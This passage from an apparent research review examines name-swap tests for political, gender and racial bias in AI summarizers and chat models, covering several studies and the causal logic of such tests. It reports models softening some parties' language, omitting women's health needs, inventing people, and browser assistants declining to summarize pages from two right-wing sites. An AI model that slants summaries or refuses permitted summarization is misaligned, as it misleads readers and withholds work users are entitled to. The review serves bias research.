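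The models did less well at preserving tone. With the replacement passages, the share of responses that kept the force of the party's language fell by about 13 points on average. Peters and colleagues suggest that models soften language more when it conflicts with the models' learned associations with a party. But the most distant party is usually at one end of the political spectrum, where the language tends to be sharper, so the replacement passages may have contained more to soften.

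Another comparison avoids this problem by keeping the passage the same and replacing only the party's name with a label such as "Party A". In the German test, GPT-5.4 softened the language less when the names were hidden. The far-right AfD benefited most from the change and the center-left SPD least. This suggests that a party's name can affect how a 2026 model rewrites a text, even when the model reports the content correctly.

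The evidence is limited. In the Dutch test, the German pattern appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong. The judges also agreed less about softening than about any other sign of partiality, and no human raters checked their verdicts. The responses presumably contained either the party's name or its label, so the judges may themselves have reacted to the name. Even so, a politician swap on current summarizers should measure softened language, because counting names would miss it.

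### Sentiment toward 1,319 politicians

Elbouanani and colleagues used far more names than any other study here. They inserted 1,319 politicians into their 450 news sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was negative, neutral or positive toward the person named. Across six languages, this produced nearly 25 million answers. The models included Llama 3, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, but newer systems have overtaken all three.

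Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, an unbiased model should give the same answer for every name. The researchers measure departures from this with an inconsistency score:

IC = (1/m) Σᵢ H(Yᵢ), where H(Yᵢ) = −Σₖ pᵢₖ log₂ pᵢₖ

Here m is the number of sentences, and pᵢₖ is the share of names for which the model gives sentence i the label k. H is the entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. A sentence that gets the same label with every name has an entropy of 0. A sentence labeled positive with 90% of the names and neutral with the other 10% has an entropy of 0.47. An even split between the three labels gives the maximum, about 1.58.

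Elbouanani and colleagues also averaged the sentiment for each political alignment, because entropy doesn't show which politicians receive more positive labels. In the example, entropy would be 0.47 whether the exceptional 10% were all far-right politicians or a random selection. Across models and languages, politicians of the left, center-left and center received more positive labels, while those of the right and far right received more negative ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

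Larger models showed stronger bias, although they also classified the sentences more accurately. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen favored some political alignments over others more strongly than the smaller versions did. Of the two Llama 3 models, only the large one showed significant bias against far-right politicians in Arabic. A larger model has probably learned more about each politician, which could help it interpret the sentence but also add associations that bias the label.

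As a control, the researchers replaced every politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. The inconsistency fell considerably, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the differences between political alignments largely disappeared. Female names still received slightly more positive labels than male ones, and Russian and other non-Western names received slightly less positive ones. This is good evidence that most of the original effect came from what the models had learned about the politicians. But the control doesn't isolate the effect of their politics, because the fictional people also lack the politicians' scandals, offices and news coverage.

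Because they cover many politicians, the sentiment results are much better evidence about political alignments than a test with two names per party. But the classifiers explicitly judge a person, which a summarizer doesn't have to do, and bias in such judgments may not appear in summaries. In Huijzer and Chen's experiment with mortgage and parole requests, an applicant's identity changed the models' decisions but had almost no detectable effect on their summaries. The sentiment results are most relevant to the scoring step of a swap test, where a chat model that rates summaries could show the same bias as these classifiers.

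### Gender in care records

Rickman compared summaries of 617 pairs of social workers' notes about older people in London. The newer summarizers were two small open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion). Two models from 2019, BART and T5, served as benchmarks.

Rickman rejected one sentiment scorer, based on the language model DistilBERT, for reacting to gender in the notes themselves. The other two, SiEBERT and Regard, both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women than for men, by 0.042 on SiEBERT's scale from 0 to 1 and by 0.007 on Regard's. For BART, the two scorers found gender gaps in opposite directions. The correlation between them was only 0.09, so they hardly measured the same thing, and a tester using just one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about BART.

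The word counts make Gemma's result easier to interpret. The table shows how often the summaries used words from Rickman's four lists.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

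Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men than for women. Its summaries of women were more positive because they included less about their problems. Care services allocate help according to need, so a more positive summary could leave a woman worse off. A more positive summary of a politician may likewise have left out something readers needed to know.

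In its summaries, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "complex", usually about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentions only health complications after a fall.

Gemma also used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often began summaries about women by saying what the text describes. These openings use up some of the limited length, which may be one reason fewer medical details followed. This phrasing habit could therefore produce several of the differences.

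A model can also produce more health words for men by inventing illnesses. To check for this, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes. Among almost 1.6 million combinations of summary and term, Rickman found 18 invented diagnoses, 11 for women and 7 for men. The differences therefore come almost entirely from what Gemma left out.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. If we treat each word in the theme counts as an independent observation, the 95% intervals around Llama 3's differences exclude gaps as large as Gemma's for physical health, mental health and appearance. However, the words are not independent, because each note contributes six summaries for each gender, so these intervals are too narrow and the p-values for Gemma's themes are too small. Gemma's sentiment result is more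 reliable because the mixed-effects model accounts for the repeated notes.

Two models of similar size and age thus had opposite results on the same test. A political swap test on one current chat model would be weak evidence about its competitors, so a useful rerun would have to include several models.

### Gender and race in news summaries

Steen and Markert used their gender swap on news articles to test seven summarizers, the newest being three sizes of Llama-2 chat. They then repeated the test with first and last names that Americans associate with Black or White people. The table gives their main results. An inclusion score of 0 means no bias. The share of men among invented people is the published hallucination score plus 0.5.

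| Summarizer | Inclusion score, gender | Men among invented people | Inclusion score, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.02 | 89% | 0.01 |
| BART, trained on XSum | 0.02 | 87% | 0.17 |
| Pegasus, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.03 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Pegasus, trained on XSum | 0.01 | 81% | 0.02 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.00 | 88% | 0.01 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.04 | 94% | 0.01 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.02 | 91% | 0.03 |

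The highest gender score was 0.04, which means that if one gender had a 50% chance of being mentioned, the other would have a 51% chance. In the race test, only BART trained on XSum stood out, and it mentioned people with Black-associated names more often.

These results concern ordinary news articles, which usually put the most important facts first. Steen and Markert point out that a summarizer can do well on such articles with simple rules such as choosing the opening sentences, which leaves little room for a person's identity to affect the summary. They expect that harder tasks, such as summarizing several articles together, could reveal more bias.

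The invented people were mostly men in all seven summarizers, because the models sometimes restored the people from the original events or added others from the same period, when men dominated the news. Llama-2's most frequent inventions include Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Richard Nixon. Changing the last names in the articles as well had only a limited effect on this skew.

The models built for summarization also credited articles to journalists who had nothing to do with them. Those trained on CNN/DailyMail often named CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum, while those trained on XSum named people who had written for the BBC. ProphetNet was also trained on CNN/DailyMail, so at least some of its mentions of Frum in summaries about Biden were probably made up too.

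BART trained on XSum sometimes described a woman as the first to hold a post when nothing in the article supported it, but it almost never did this for men. Its summaries contain "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. An inclusion score can't detect this, because the woman appears in the summary either way.

### The same gender test on models of 2025

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) reused Steen and Markert's gender swap on eight newer models. HALF is a collection of 12 fairness tests, from medical questions to hiring, that gives more weight to areas where bias would do more harm. News summarization is in its lowest harm category. Each model gets a score from 0 to 1 on each test, and higher means fairer.

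| Model | Summarization score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 |

Surprisingly, a small open model came first and GPT-4.1, one of the most capable of the eight, came last. The score combines inclusion bias with hallucination bias, so ranking last doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4.1 tends to leave out one gender. Steen and Markert had found very little inclusion bias and a great deal of hallucination bias.

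The hallucination score also ignores how many people a model invents. A summarizer that invents two men gets the worst possible score, while one that invents a hundred men and a hundred women gets a perfect one. If GPT-4.1 invents fewer people than the small models, its score is based on fewer names and is less reliable. Some scores had wide margins of error even for Steen and Markert's older models, which invented people often. For Pegasus trained on CNN/DailyMail, the interval corresponds to a male share of 64% to 100%. Reporting both parts of the HALF score along with the number of invented people would show whether the newer models have a problem that matters to readers.

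Mekky and colleagues also found that a model's fairness in one area doesn't predict its fairness in another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.64 on summarization but 0.08 on a test of whether misleading cues change its answers to medical questions. Across the eight models, summarization scores correlate negatively, at about −0.5, with scores on a test of social stereotypes. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these scores don't support using one fairness test as a substitute for another. This weakens any inference from sentiment labels or care notes to political summaries.

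### Political summaries without swaps

Three recent studies examined political summaries directly, without changing any names. Huang and colleagues used their FairNews dataset to compare 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Larger models were often fairer than very small ones, but the largest in each family was not the best. Medium-sized models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, produced the most balanced results. All the families tended to give too little space to centrist content and too much to partisan content.

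The researchers then tried four prompts designed to reduce bias, ranging from a simple instruction to a description of each outlet's political leaning. A step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent improvement. None of the prompts much changed how closely the summaries matched the articles' sentiment toward people and organizations, although one explicitly asked the model to preserve it. The prompts also caused summaries from all three families to leave out more of the people, places and organizations in the articles.

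Huang and colleagues suspect that sentiment toward particular people is too deeply embedded in a model for prompting to change. But their measure compares a summary with its sources, not one politician with another. A model that describes everyone in more neutral terms would score badly even if it treated all politicians alike, and Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries often make the news more neutral. A swap test could distinguish a general preference for neutral language from a difference in how a model treats politicians.

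Cunningham and colleagues studied 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They tested five summarizers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. After allowing for when each person spoke, they found that the Claude models represented left-of-center speakers more fully. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, showed the same tendency, but only when it summarized each speech separately and then combined the summaries. When it summarized the whole debate at once, it left out so many speakers that no party difference was detectable.

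The summaries favored left-of-center speakers mainly by including more of what they said, not by making fewer unsupported claims. Party may not be the cause, however. Speeches from the left may, for example, have contained more concrete proposals, which are easier to summarize. Attributing the same speech to members of different parties would test that explanation.

In the browser audit, Xia and colleagues found that Microsoft Edge made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral but only 34% of left-leaning ones. The two rates were nearly equal for Google Chrome (28% and 30%) and Perplexity's Comet (19% and 21%). The articles alone can't explain why only Edge treated the two sides so differently. Edge may be responding to the articles' politics, or it may remove a style of writing that right-leaning outlets use more often.

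These studies cover things that a politician swap misses. Summaries of parliamentary debates or rival news reports show who gets space when politicians compete for it, but Zhou and Tan had to exclude every article that names both Trump and Biden. Audits of real products can also reveal behavior unrelated to the names in the text. Xia and colleagues planned to include the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarize pages from either site, even though the articles were accessible. Readers of those sites would notice this at once, but altering articles from other outlets would not have revealed it.

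None of these studies can establish whether a name or party causes a difference, but a swap on the same material could. To test Edge, someone could put right-leaning articles on a private web page, swap the Republican and Democratic names, and see whether the browser still makes the articles more neutral at the same rate.

### Paired prompts from AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models for political bias with matched inputs, but they vary the user's request rather than a source text. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude, published in November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy. A model then grades whether Claude was equally helpful to both. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses several wordings of questions on each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative,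 and checks the answers for signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage or the model expressing its own political opinions.

Good answers to two such prompts should differ in content, so the grader has to decide whether two different arguments are equally good. That requires more judgment than comparing summaries of the same article. In an entity-swap test, the ideal summaries are identical apart from the name, at least when the events fit both politicians. A model could write equally strong essays for both parties and still leave one politician's name out of summaries more often.

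### The studies side by side

| Study | What changed | Task | Models | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Party names and passages | Stating a party's position | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 Flash | 15 German and Dutch parties | Positions reported faithfully; GPT-5.4 softened German parties' language more when it saw their names |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Politicians' names | Labeling sentiment | Seven, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini | 1,319 names in 450 sentences, six languages | Left and center favored over the far right; much weaker with fictional names |
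| Rickman | Gender | Summarizing care notes | Llama 3, Gemma, BART, T5 | 617 pairs | No significant difference for Llama 3; Gemma understated women's health needs |
| Steen and Markert | Gender | Summarizing news | BART, Pegasus, Llama-2 | 13,660 texts from 683 articles | Little inclusion bias; invented people mostly men |
| Steen and Markert | Race | Summarizing news | The same seven summarizers | 12,240 texts | Little inclusion bias, except in one BART model |
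| Mekky and colleagues | Gender | Summarizing news | Eight, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Texts made by Steen and Markert's method | Fairness scores from 0.30 to 0.75; more capable models not fairer |
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing | Summarizing several articles | 13 open models | Events covered by left, center and right outlets | Medium-sized models fairest; sentiment toward people hard to correct |
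| Cunningham and colleagues | Nothing | Summarizing debates | Five, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,242 speeches | Left-of-center speakers represented more fully by most models |
| Xia and colleagues | Nothing | Summarizing web pages | Chrome, Edge, Comet | 13,777 articles | Edge neutralized right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones |

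## What a difference shows about the model

A sound swap test shows that changing the name changed the summaries, on average, for the articles tested and at the settings used. This is a causal result, because the tester changed only the name and the controls ruled out chance and editing damage. People usually want to know whether the model treats a party differently, whether it is prejudiced, which part of its training is responsible, or whether it is fair, but they can't determine any of these from Δ alone.

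### From the name to the party

A swap from Trump to Biden changes the party and much else besides.

| | Trump | Biden | Obama | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Democrat | Democrat | Republican |
| Position in 2020 | President | Former vice president | Former president | Former president |
| Position from January 20, 2021 | Former president | President | Former president | Former president |
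| Age at the start of 2020 | 73 | 77 | 58 | 73 |
| Main role in news from 2007 to 2015 | Businessman and television host | Senator, then vice president | Senator, then president | President until 2009 |
| Surname is also an ordinary word | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The swapped names also differ in fame. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020), a study of first names in language models, reports 2,844,894 US media mentions for Donald Trump and 373,952 for Hillary Clinton. Spelling can matter too, because a name that splits into more tokens uses up more of a token limit.

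Suppose each attribute adds a fixed amount to the number of mentions. Then

Δ = β₁ × (difference in party) + β₂ × (difference in office) + β₃ × (difference in coverage) + β₄ × (difference in age) + β₅ × (difference in tokens)

The test gives one number, Δ, but the equation has five unknown β's. If Δ is 0.3 mentions, party could account for all of it, or coverage could add 0.5 while party subtracts 0.2. Testing more articles would make the estimate of Δ more precise but wouldn't show how much each factor contributes.

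Comparing K politicians gives K − 1 independent differences, so adding Obama and Bush raises the number from one to three. Party cannot be the whole cause, because abstractive summaries named Trump less often than Bush, and both are Republicans. But Trump was also the only one of the four who did not appear as a public officeholder in news from 2007 to 2015, and the only one whom the House had impeached. Either fact could explain the result as well as Trump's politics could.

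A sample of a few hundred politicians would allow a regression:

mₖ = α + β₁ partyₖ + β₂ officeₖ + β₃ ln(coverageₖ) + β₄ ageₖ + β₅ tokensₖ + pₖ

Here mₖ is politician k's average number of mentions when every name appears in the same articles, and pₖ, the random effect for politicians, is whatever remains peculiar to that person. β₁ is the gap between Republicans and Democrats who are alike in the other four respects, so the regression requires that such people exist. If no Democrat in the sample matches Trump's coverage, the tester should report his result separately.

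The tester also has to decide which attributes to hold fixed. Suppose newspapers wrote more harshly about one party's politicians and the model learned from those newspapers. Controlling for the tone of past coverage could then make the party gap disappear from the estimate, although readers would still see it in the summaries. Both estimates are worth reporting, because the one without the control describes the gap readers see and the one with it shows whether party has an effect beyond that of past coverage.

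### Knowledge conflicts

A summarizer has learned facts about politicians, and a swap contradicts some of them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) studied such conflicts in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage, and asked again. In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought.

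Their measure is the memorization ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

where pₒ is how often the model gives the original answer and pₛ how often it gives the substitute. When the answers had also appeared in the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Models that could only copy a span from the passage had a ratio near zero, but in at least 15% of cases they switched to some third answer. An extractive summarizer could likewise pick different sentences because the altered article is odd, without any preference between the politicians.

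The same ratio can be computed for a swap test. Suppose Trump's name replaces Biden's in 1,000 articles, and 570 of the summaries name Trump while 30 name Biden. The ratio is 30/(570 + 30), or 5%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a version for single entities, which a tester could compute for each politician. If the ratio is 5% for Biden articles and 1% for Trump articles, training interferes more when Trump replaces Biden than when Biden replaces Trump. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the original fact.

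Longpre and colleagues' models are old, but newer models still have the problem. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) recorded how a set of models answered various questions, then gave them passages that agreed or disagreed with their answers. One question was about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to a boulder, a plausible contradictory passage attributed them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

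Passages that contradicted the models' training hardly affected them when they only had to copy a sentence, but all of them did worse on such passages when they had to answer from the passage alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the most advanced model in the study, had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its training. Summarizing falls between the two tasks, closer to copying for an extractive model and closer to answering for an abstractive one.

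The quality of the altered text also affects whether a model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results. Models kept to their training in 47% of cases after simple entity substitutions, but they followed the passage in 96% of cases when it argued fluently for the false answer. A name swap is a simple substitution, so it probably produces more conflict than a well-written false article would. Failed swaps add to the conflict, because the text then contradicts itself as well as the model's training.

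A model that checks the summaries can have the same problem. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether answers matched a reference answer. Its agreement with people was 0.79, while people's agreement with each other was 0.90. In one case it rejected an answer that faithfully repeated a passage's absurd advice on toothache, because the advice was harmful. A model checking a summary against an altered article might reject "Trump signed the memorandum" because Biden actually signed it. This error would affect only the summaries of altered articles.

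### "Vice President Biden": political bias or old news?

The training text for Zhou and Tan's abstractive models probably ends by 2019, so it describes Biden as vice president and, later, Trump as president. As a result, "President Biden" in an original article from 2021 unexpectedly contradicted the models' training, while "President Trump" in the altered version agreed with it.

One BART pair shows both influences in a single sentence. The article is about Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of Congress whom Trump had publicly supported. When Biden's name replaces Trump's, the summary begins with the claim that "Vice President Joe Biden" endorsed her. The endorsement presumably comes from the altered article, and "Vice President" from BART's training.

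Outdated knowledge and hostility to Biden would produce different errors. If outdated knowledge is the cause, the mistakes should depend on when people changed jobs and affect both parties. Summaries of articles from late 2021 should still call Mike Pence "Vice President" and sometimes call Kamala Harris "Senator". A model trained on later news should not make these mistakes. If the cause is hostility to Democrats, the summaries should also downgrade the titles of Democrats whose jobs hadn't changed.

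Zhou and Tan didn't run this comparison, but their examples point to outdated knowledge as the cause. The wrong title appears in summaries of unaltered articles, and PEGASUS also called Michelle Obama "first lady" in 2021. The same kind of error therefore gave one Democrat a lower office than he held and another a title she no longer had. Calling the president the vice president is still a defect because it misinforms readers, but it isn't good evidence of a political preference.

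A current model has probably learned that Biden signed the cyber-defense memorandum in 2021, so the altered article would now contradict its training instead of the original. If a rerun on the same articles gave a different Δ, this reversal could be the cause, rather than a change in how models treat the two men. Using articles published after the model's training ended keeps memory of particular events from affecting the result, though the model will still have learned who the politicians are.

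### Associations that come with a name

A name can affect a model's output even when the input contradicts no facts. Shwartz and colleagues gave several language models prompts that ended in a first name and looked at the most probable next word. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, often predicted the surname of a famous person.

| First name and surname | Name alone | "A new report from CNN says that…" | "A newly published biography of…" | "I want to introduce you to my best friend…" |
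|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 70.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% | 34.1% |
| Hillary Clinton | 80.9% | 91.6% | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Bernie Sanders | 66.8% | 95.9% | 84.8% | 24.9% |

"Trump" is a sensible guess in a news report, but the model also gave it a probability of about a third when the prompt was about somebody's best friend, where it is a poor guess. The setting can also change which person the model predicts. After "Marco", it predicted "Rubio" in the news prompt and "Polo" in the biography prompt.

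The models then completed sentences such as "Donald is a", and a sentiment scorer rated the results. For GPT-2 XL, the average negative score over all names was 0.331, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Donald scored 0.546, Barack 0.509 and Hillary 0.490, so the first names of well-known politicians from both parties had more negative results than average. Alice had the most negative score (0.620), which shows how hard it is to explain the result for a single name.

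These associations depend on a model's training data. In the news prompt, GPT-2 XL's most probable continuation was the famous surname for 62% of people in the news. For GPT, an earlier model trained on fiction, the figure was 7%.

But an association doesn't necessarily affect how a model performs a task. Shwartz and colleagues also swapped the two names in short stories and checked whether models changed their answers to questions about them. Models trained on SQuAD, a collection of reading questions, changed between 7% and 16% of their answers. One model trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about whom a sentence refers to, changed 2.5%, and 0.2% after extra training on exam questions. So a tester who finds that a model associates Trump with impeachment still has to show that the association affects its summaries.

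A swap test can support a claim of political bias if a model's summaries are less favorable to one party across many politicians, in articles that fit all of them, after the tester has set aside outdated facts. Zhou and Tan's results don't meet that standard. A claim of prejudice would go further, since the word normally describes a person's attitude, and a swap test can't find an attitude in a model.

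### From the output to its origin

A given Δ could come from the general text the model was pretrained on, the example summaries it was fine-tuned on, the prompt, or the decoding method, which chooses the words of the summary. The most detailed attempt to trace a summarizer's errors back to pretraining is about nationality.

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) swapped the names in the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies from 15 countries. In one, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, while the text still described a French champion. According to BART's summary, he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother, none of which was in the article. The researchers counted a summary as an error if it gave the nationality associated with the inserted name.

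Before fine-tuning, the models were also asked to fill in the country in "[Name] is a citizen of ___". The table compares these guesses with the errors in the models' summaries after fine-tuning on XSum.

| Origin of the inserted name | BART: correct guesses | BART: summaries with the error | PEGASUS: correct guesses | PEGASUS: summaries with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
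| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

The more strongly a pretrained model linked a country's names to that country, the more often its summaries contained the error. The rank correlation across countries was about 0.8 for both models. PEGASUS made fewer errors than BART partly because it copied more, about eight consecutive words at a time compared with BART's two.

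One possible explanation was that the models remembered these particular people from Wikipedia, so Ladhak and colleagues tried names from another source. The error rates were 4% for German names and 2% for French, but 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese. The models had evidently learned something about kinds of names, not only about individuals.

Changing the fine-tuning changed how many errors appeared, but not which nationalities had the most. Fine-tuning all of BART gave an overall error rate of 12.9%. Training only small added components, called adapters, cut the rate to 6.7%. Training only the last layer cut it to 4.6%, but also made the summaries copy more. Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* articles instead of XSum also reduced the errors.

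This is good evidence that pretraining determined the pattern and that later choices determined its size. But the evidence is a correlation across 15 countries, because nobody pretrained a second BART on different text. Ladhak and colleagues also do not settle why the association was stronger for Asian names. The cause may be stereotyped descriptions, or it may be that Japanese and Vietnamese names identify a single country more clearly than, say, Swahili names do.

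Models can acquire knowledge from fine-tuning as well as pretraining. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) suggests comparing answers that appeared in the fine-tuning data with answers that didn't. In one of Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the memorization ratio was 27.1% for answers that appeared and 1.5% for those that didn't, so most of the knowledge that overrode the passage came from fine-tuning. For summaries, a tester could compare politicians who were prominent during the years CNN/DailyMail covers with politicians who became equally famous afterward.

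Longpre and colleagues also added passages with substituted answers to the training data, which cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. A developer could do the same with swapped articles and summaries. If Δ then fell to zero, that would show fine-tuning can remove the effect, but not that fine-tuning caused it.

Decoding can magnify a tiny preference. Suppose that at some point in a summary, the model has to choose between the politician's name and "the president". It gives the name a probability of 0.52 if the article is about Biden and 0.48 if it is about Trump. At temperature T, a probability p becomes

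p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Temperature | Biden named | Trump named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The magnification is smaller over a whole collection because most articles aren't so close to the point where the summary changes. Still, summarizers of Zhou and Tan's period usually searched for the most probable text instead of sampling, so some of the differences in their summaries may reflect only slight preferences.

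Testers outside a company can vary the prompt and often the temperature, but they can't retrain a closed chat model. They could look inside an open one, where some components seem to promote the text's version of a fact and others the version learned in training. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which such components swapped roles when the conflict between the two versions changed slightly, so switching one off is not a reliable way to find the cause of a difference. For most current products, that cause will remain unknown.

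### From no difference to fairness

A Δ near zero, even with a narrow interval, means only that the name made little difference to the chosen feature. The summaries of both versions can still be bad. For example, PEGASUS summaries included an invented reader of Amanda Gorman's inaugural poem whether the article named Biden or Trump. Both summaries are false, but the paired difference in invented readers is zero.

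A summarizer can also favor one side of an issue without reacting to names. For example, an article about a tax bill might give four arguments for it and four against, and the summary might keep three of the arguments for the bill and one against, whichever senator the article names. Every paired difference is then zero, but the share of supporting arguments rises from 50% in the article to 75% in the summary. If one party supports the bill, its voters will like these summaries better.

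To find this kind of slant, the tester has to compare each summary with its article, or swap the policy and keep the name. For example, a fictional senator could vote for a higher minimum wage in one version and against it in the other, with the arguments swapped to match.

Two causes can also cancel each other out. If outdated knowledge adds 0.2 mentions of a politician and some other association removes 0.2, Δ is zero. When a new model corrects the outdated fact, a difference appears, even though the association causing it was already present in the old model. Splitting the articles by whether they conflict with the model's training would reveal both effects.

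### Can a tester change only the identity?

Under the usual causal definition, a person faces discrimination if they would have received better treatment had only their race been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that the same framework underlies definitions of algorithmic fairness. There is a long-running dispute about whether it makes sense to imagine changing only a person's race.

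*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a bundle of elements, some of which can vary separately, rather than as a single thing that an experiment could change. A researcher can show people a racial cue, such as a name, or study a changeable element within one group.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raises a deeper objection. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a newspaper free. Kohler-Hausmann disputes the view, common among researchers, that such an experiment isolates the effect of race, arguing that if race is a product of social history, it affects what a person's other traits mean. Two job applicants of different races may both list a high-school diploma, but after decades of segregated and neglected schools, an employer may read the two diplomas differently,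 so the applicants differ in more than race even though they look the same on paper.

On this view, experiments with matched applicants can still provide evidence of discrimination because most people agree that those applicants deserve equal treatment, a judgment the experiment itself can't establish. Kohler-Hausmann's clearest example is a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts. Whether turning the man down is discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may expect applicants to wear.

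One answer is to study perceptions. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose asking what happens when a decision-maker perceives a different race, which an experiment can arrange. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, prefers to speak of signals. To learn whether authenticity raises a painting's price, a researcher can offer a genuine painting as a forgery and watch the bids, without changing the painting itself. A name on a résumé works the same way if it signals race to the people who read it.

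Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that perceiving someone's race often includes beliefs about other things, such as income. Researchers then have to decide whether those beliefs are part of the effect or something to control for, and that decision rests on a view of fair treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers should state and defend that view, not that such tests are impossible.

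The objection matters little for an entity swap as long as the claim is about the name, because the tester changes a text and not a person. Weinberger's account fits this well. It also suggests checking claims about party by asking the model which party each politician belongs to, because a name doesn't signal a party if the model can't link it to one.

The objection is strong when the claim is about party. In the sentence "The senator voted against the president's bill," the vote is routine if the senator belongs to the other party, but it may be the main news if the senator belongs to the president's party. Party changes the meaning of the vote much as race changes the meaning of the diploma, so the two versions are not equivalent stories even though they differ in one word. It could therefore be correct to summarize them differently. Signal manipulation can show that the party label caused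 the change in the summary, but whether the change was wrong depends on what a summary should do.

### Should the two summaries match?

The argument for matching summaries is that the reader asked for a summary of this article. The reporter has already decided what matters, and if a vote is surprising, a competent article explains why. A summarizer that adds its own view of who is important changes the reporter's emphasis without the reader knowing.

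Zhou and Tan describe a way to exploit a summarizer whose summaries change with the politician's name. Someone who dislikes the summary of an article about Trump could replace his name with Biden's, run the summarizer, and put Trump's name back in the summary. The result would look like an ordinary summary of the original article.

One argument against expecting the summaries to match is that people read news with background knowledge, and reporters rely on it. A president who meets the leader of a hostile country may be repeating an old policy or breaking with it, depending on who the president is. A summarizer without that knowledge would miss the difference whenever the article leaves it implicit. Zhou and Tan acknowledge that distinct representations of politicians "may indicate a nuanced model", but add that this doesn't justify every difference. They deliberately leave open what an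 ideal summary would be.

One of the BART pairs is a useful test of the argument from background knowledge. An article for the fifth anniversary of the Paris climate agreement, in December 2020, reported that the Biden administration seemed ready to rejoin. The summary of the original includes this, but the summary of the version with Trump's name swapped in leaves it out. Trump had just taken the United States out of the agreement, so a plan by him to rejoin would have been astonishing, and an editor would have put it first. News judgment therefore can't explain the difference between the summaries.

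Matching summaries are the better default for a tool that people ask to summarize an article, at least when the events fit both politicians. Anyone who defends a difference should be able to name the background fact that makes it useful. As a benchmark, editors could each summarize one version of a routine article without seeing the other, and the tester could compute Δ for the editors as well as for the model. If the editors' Δ is close to zero and the model's isn't, the model's difference is hard to defend as professional judgment.

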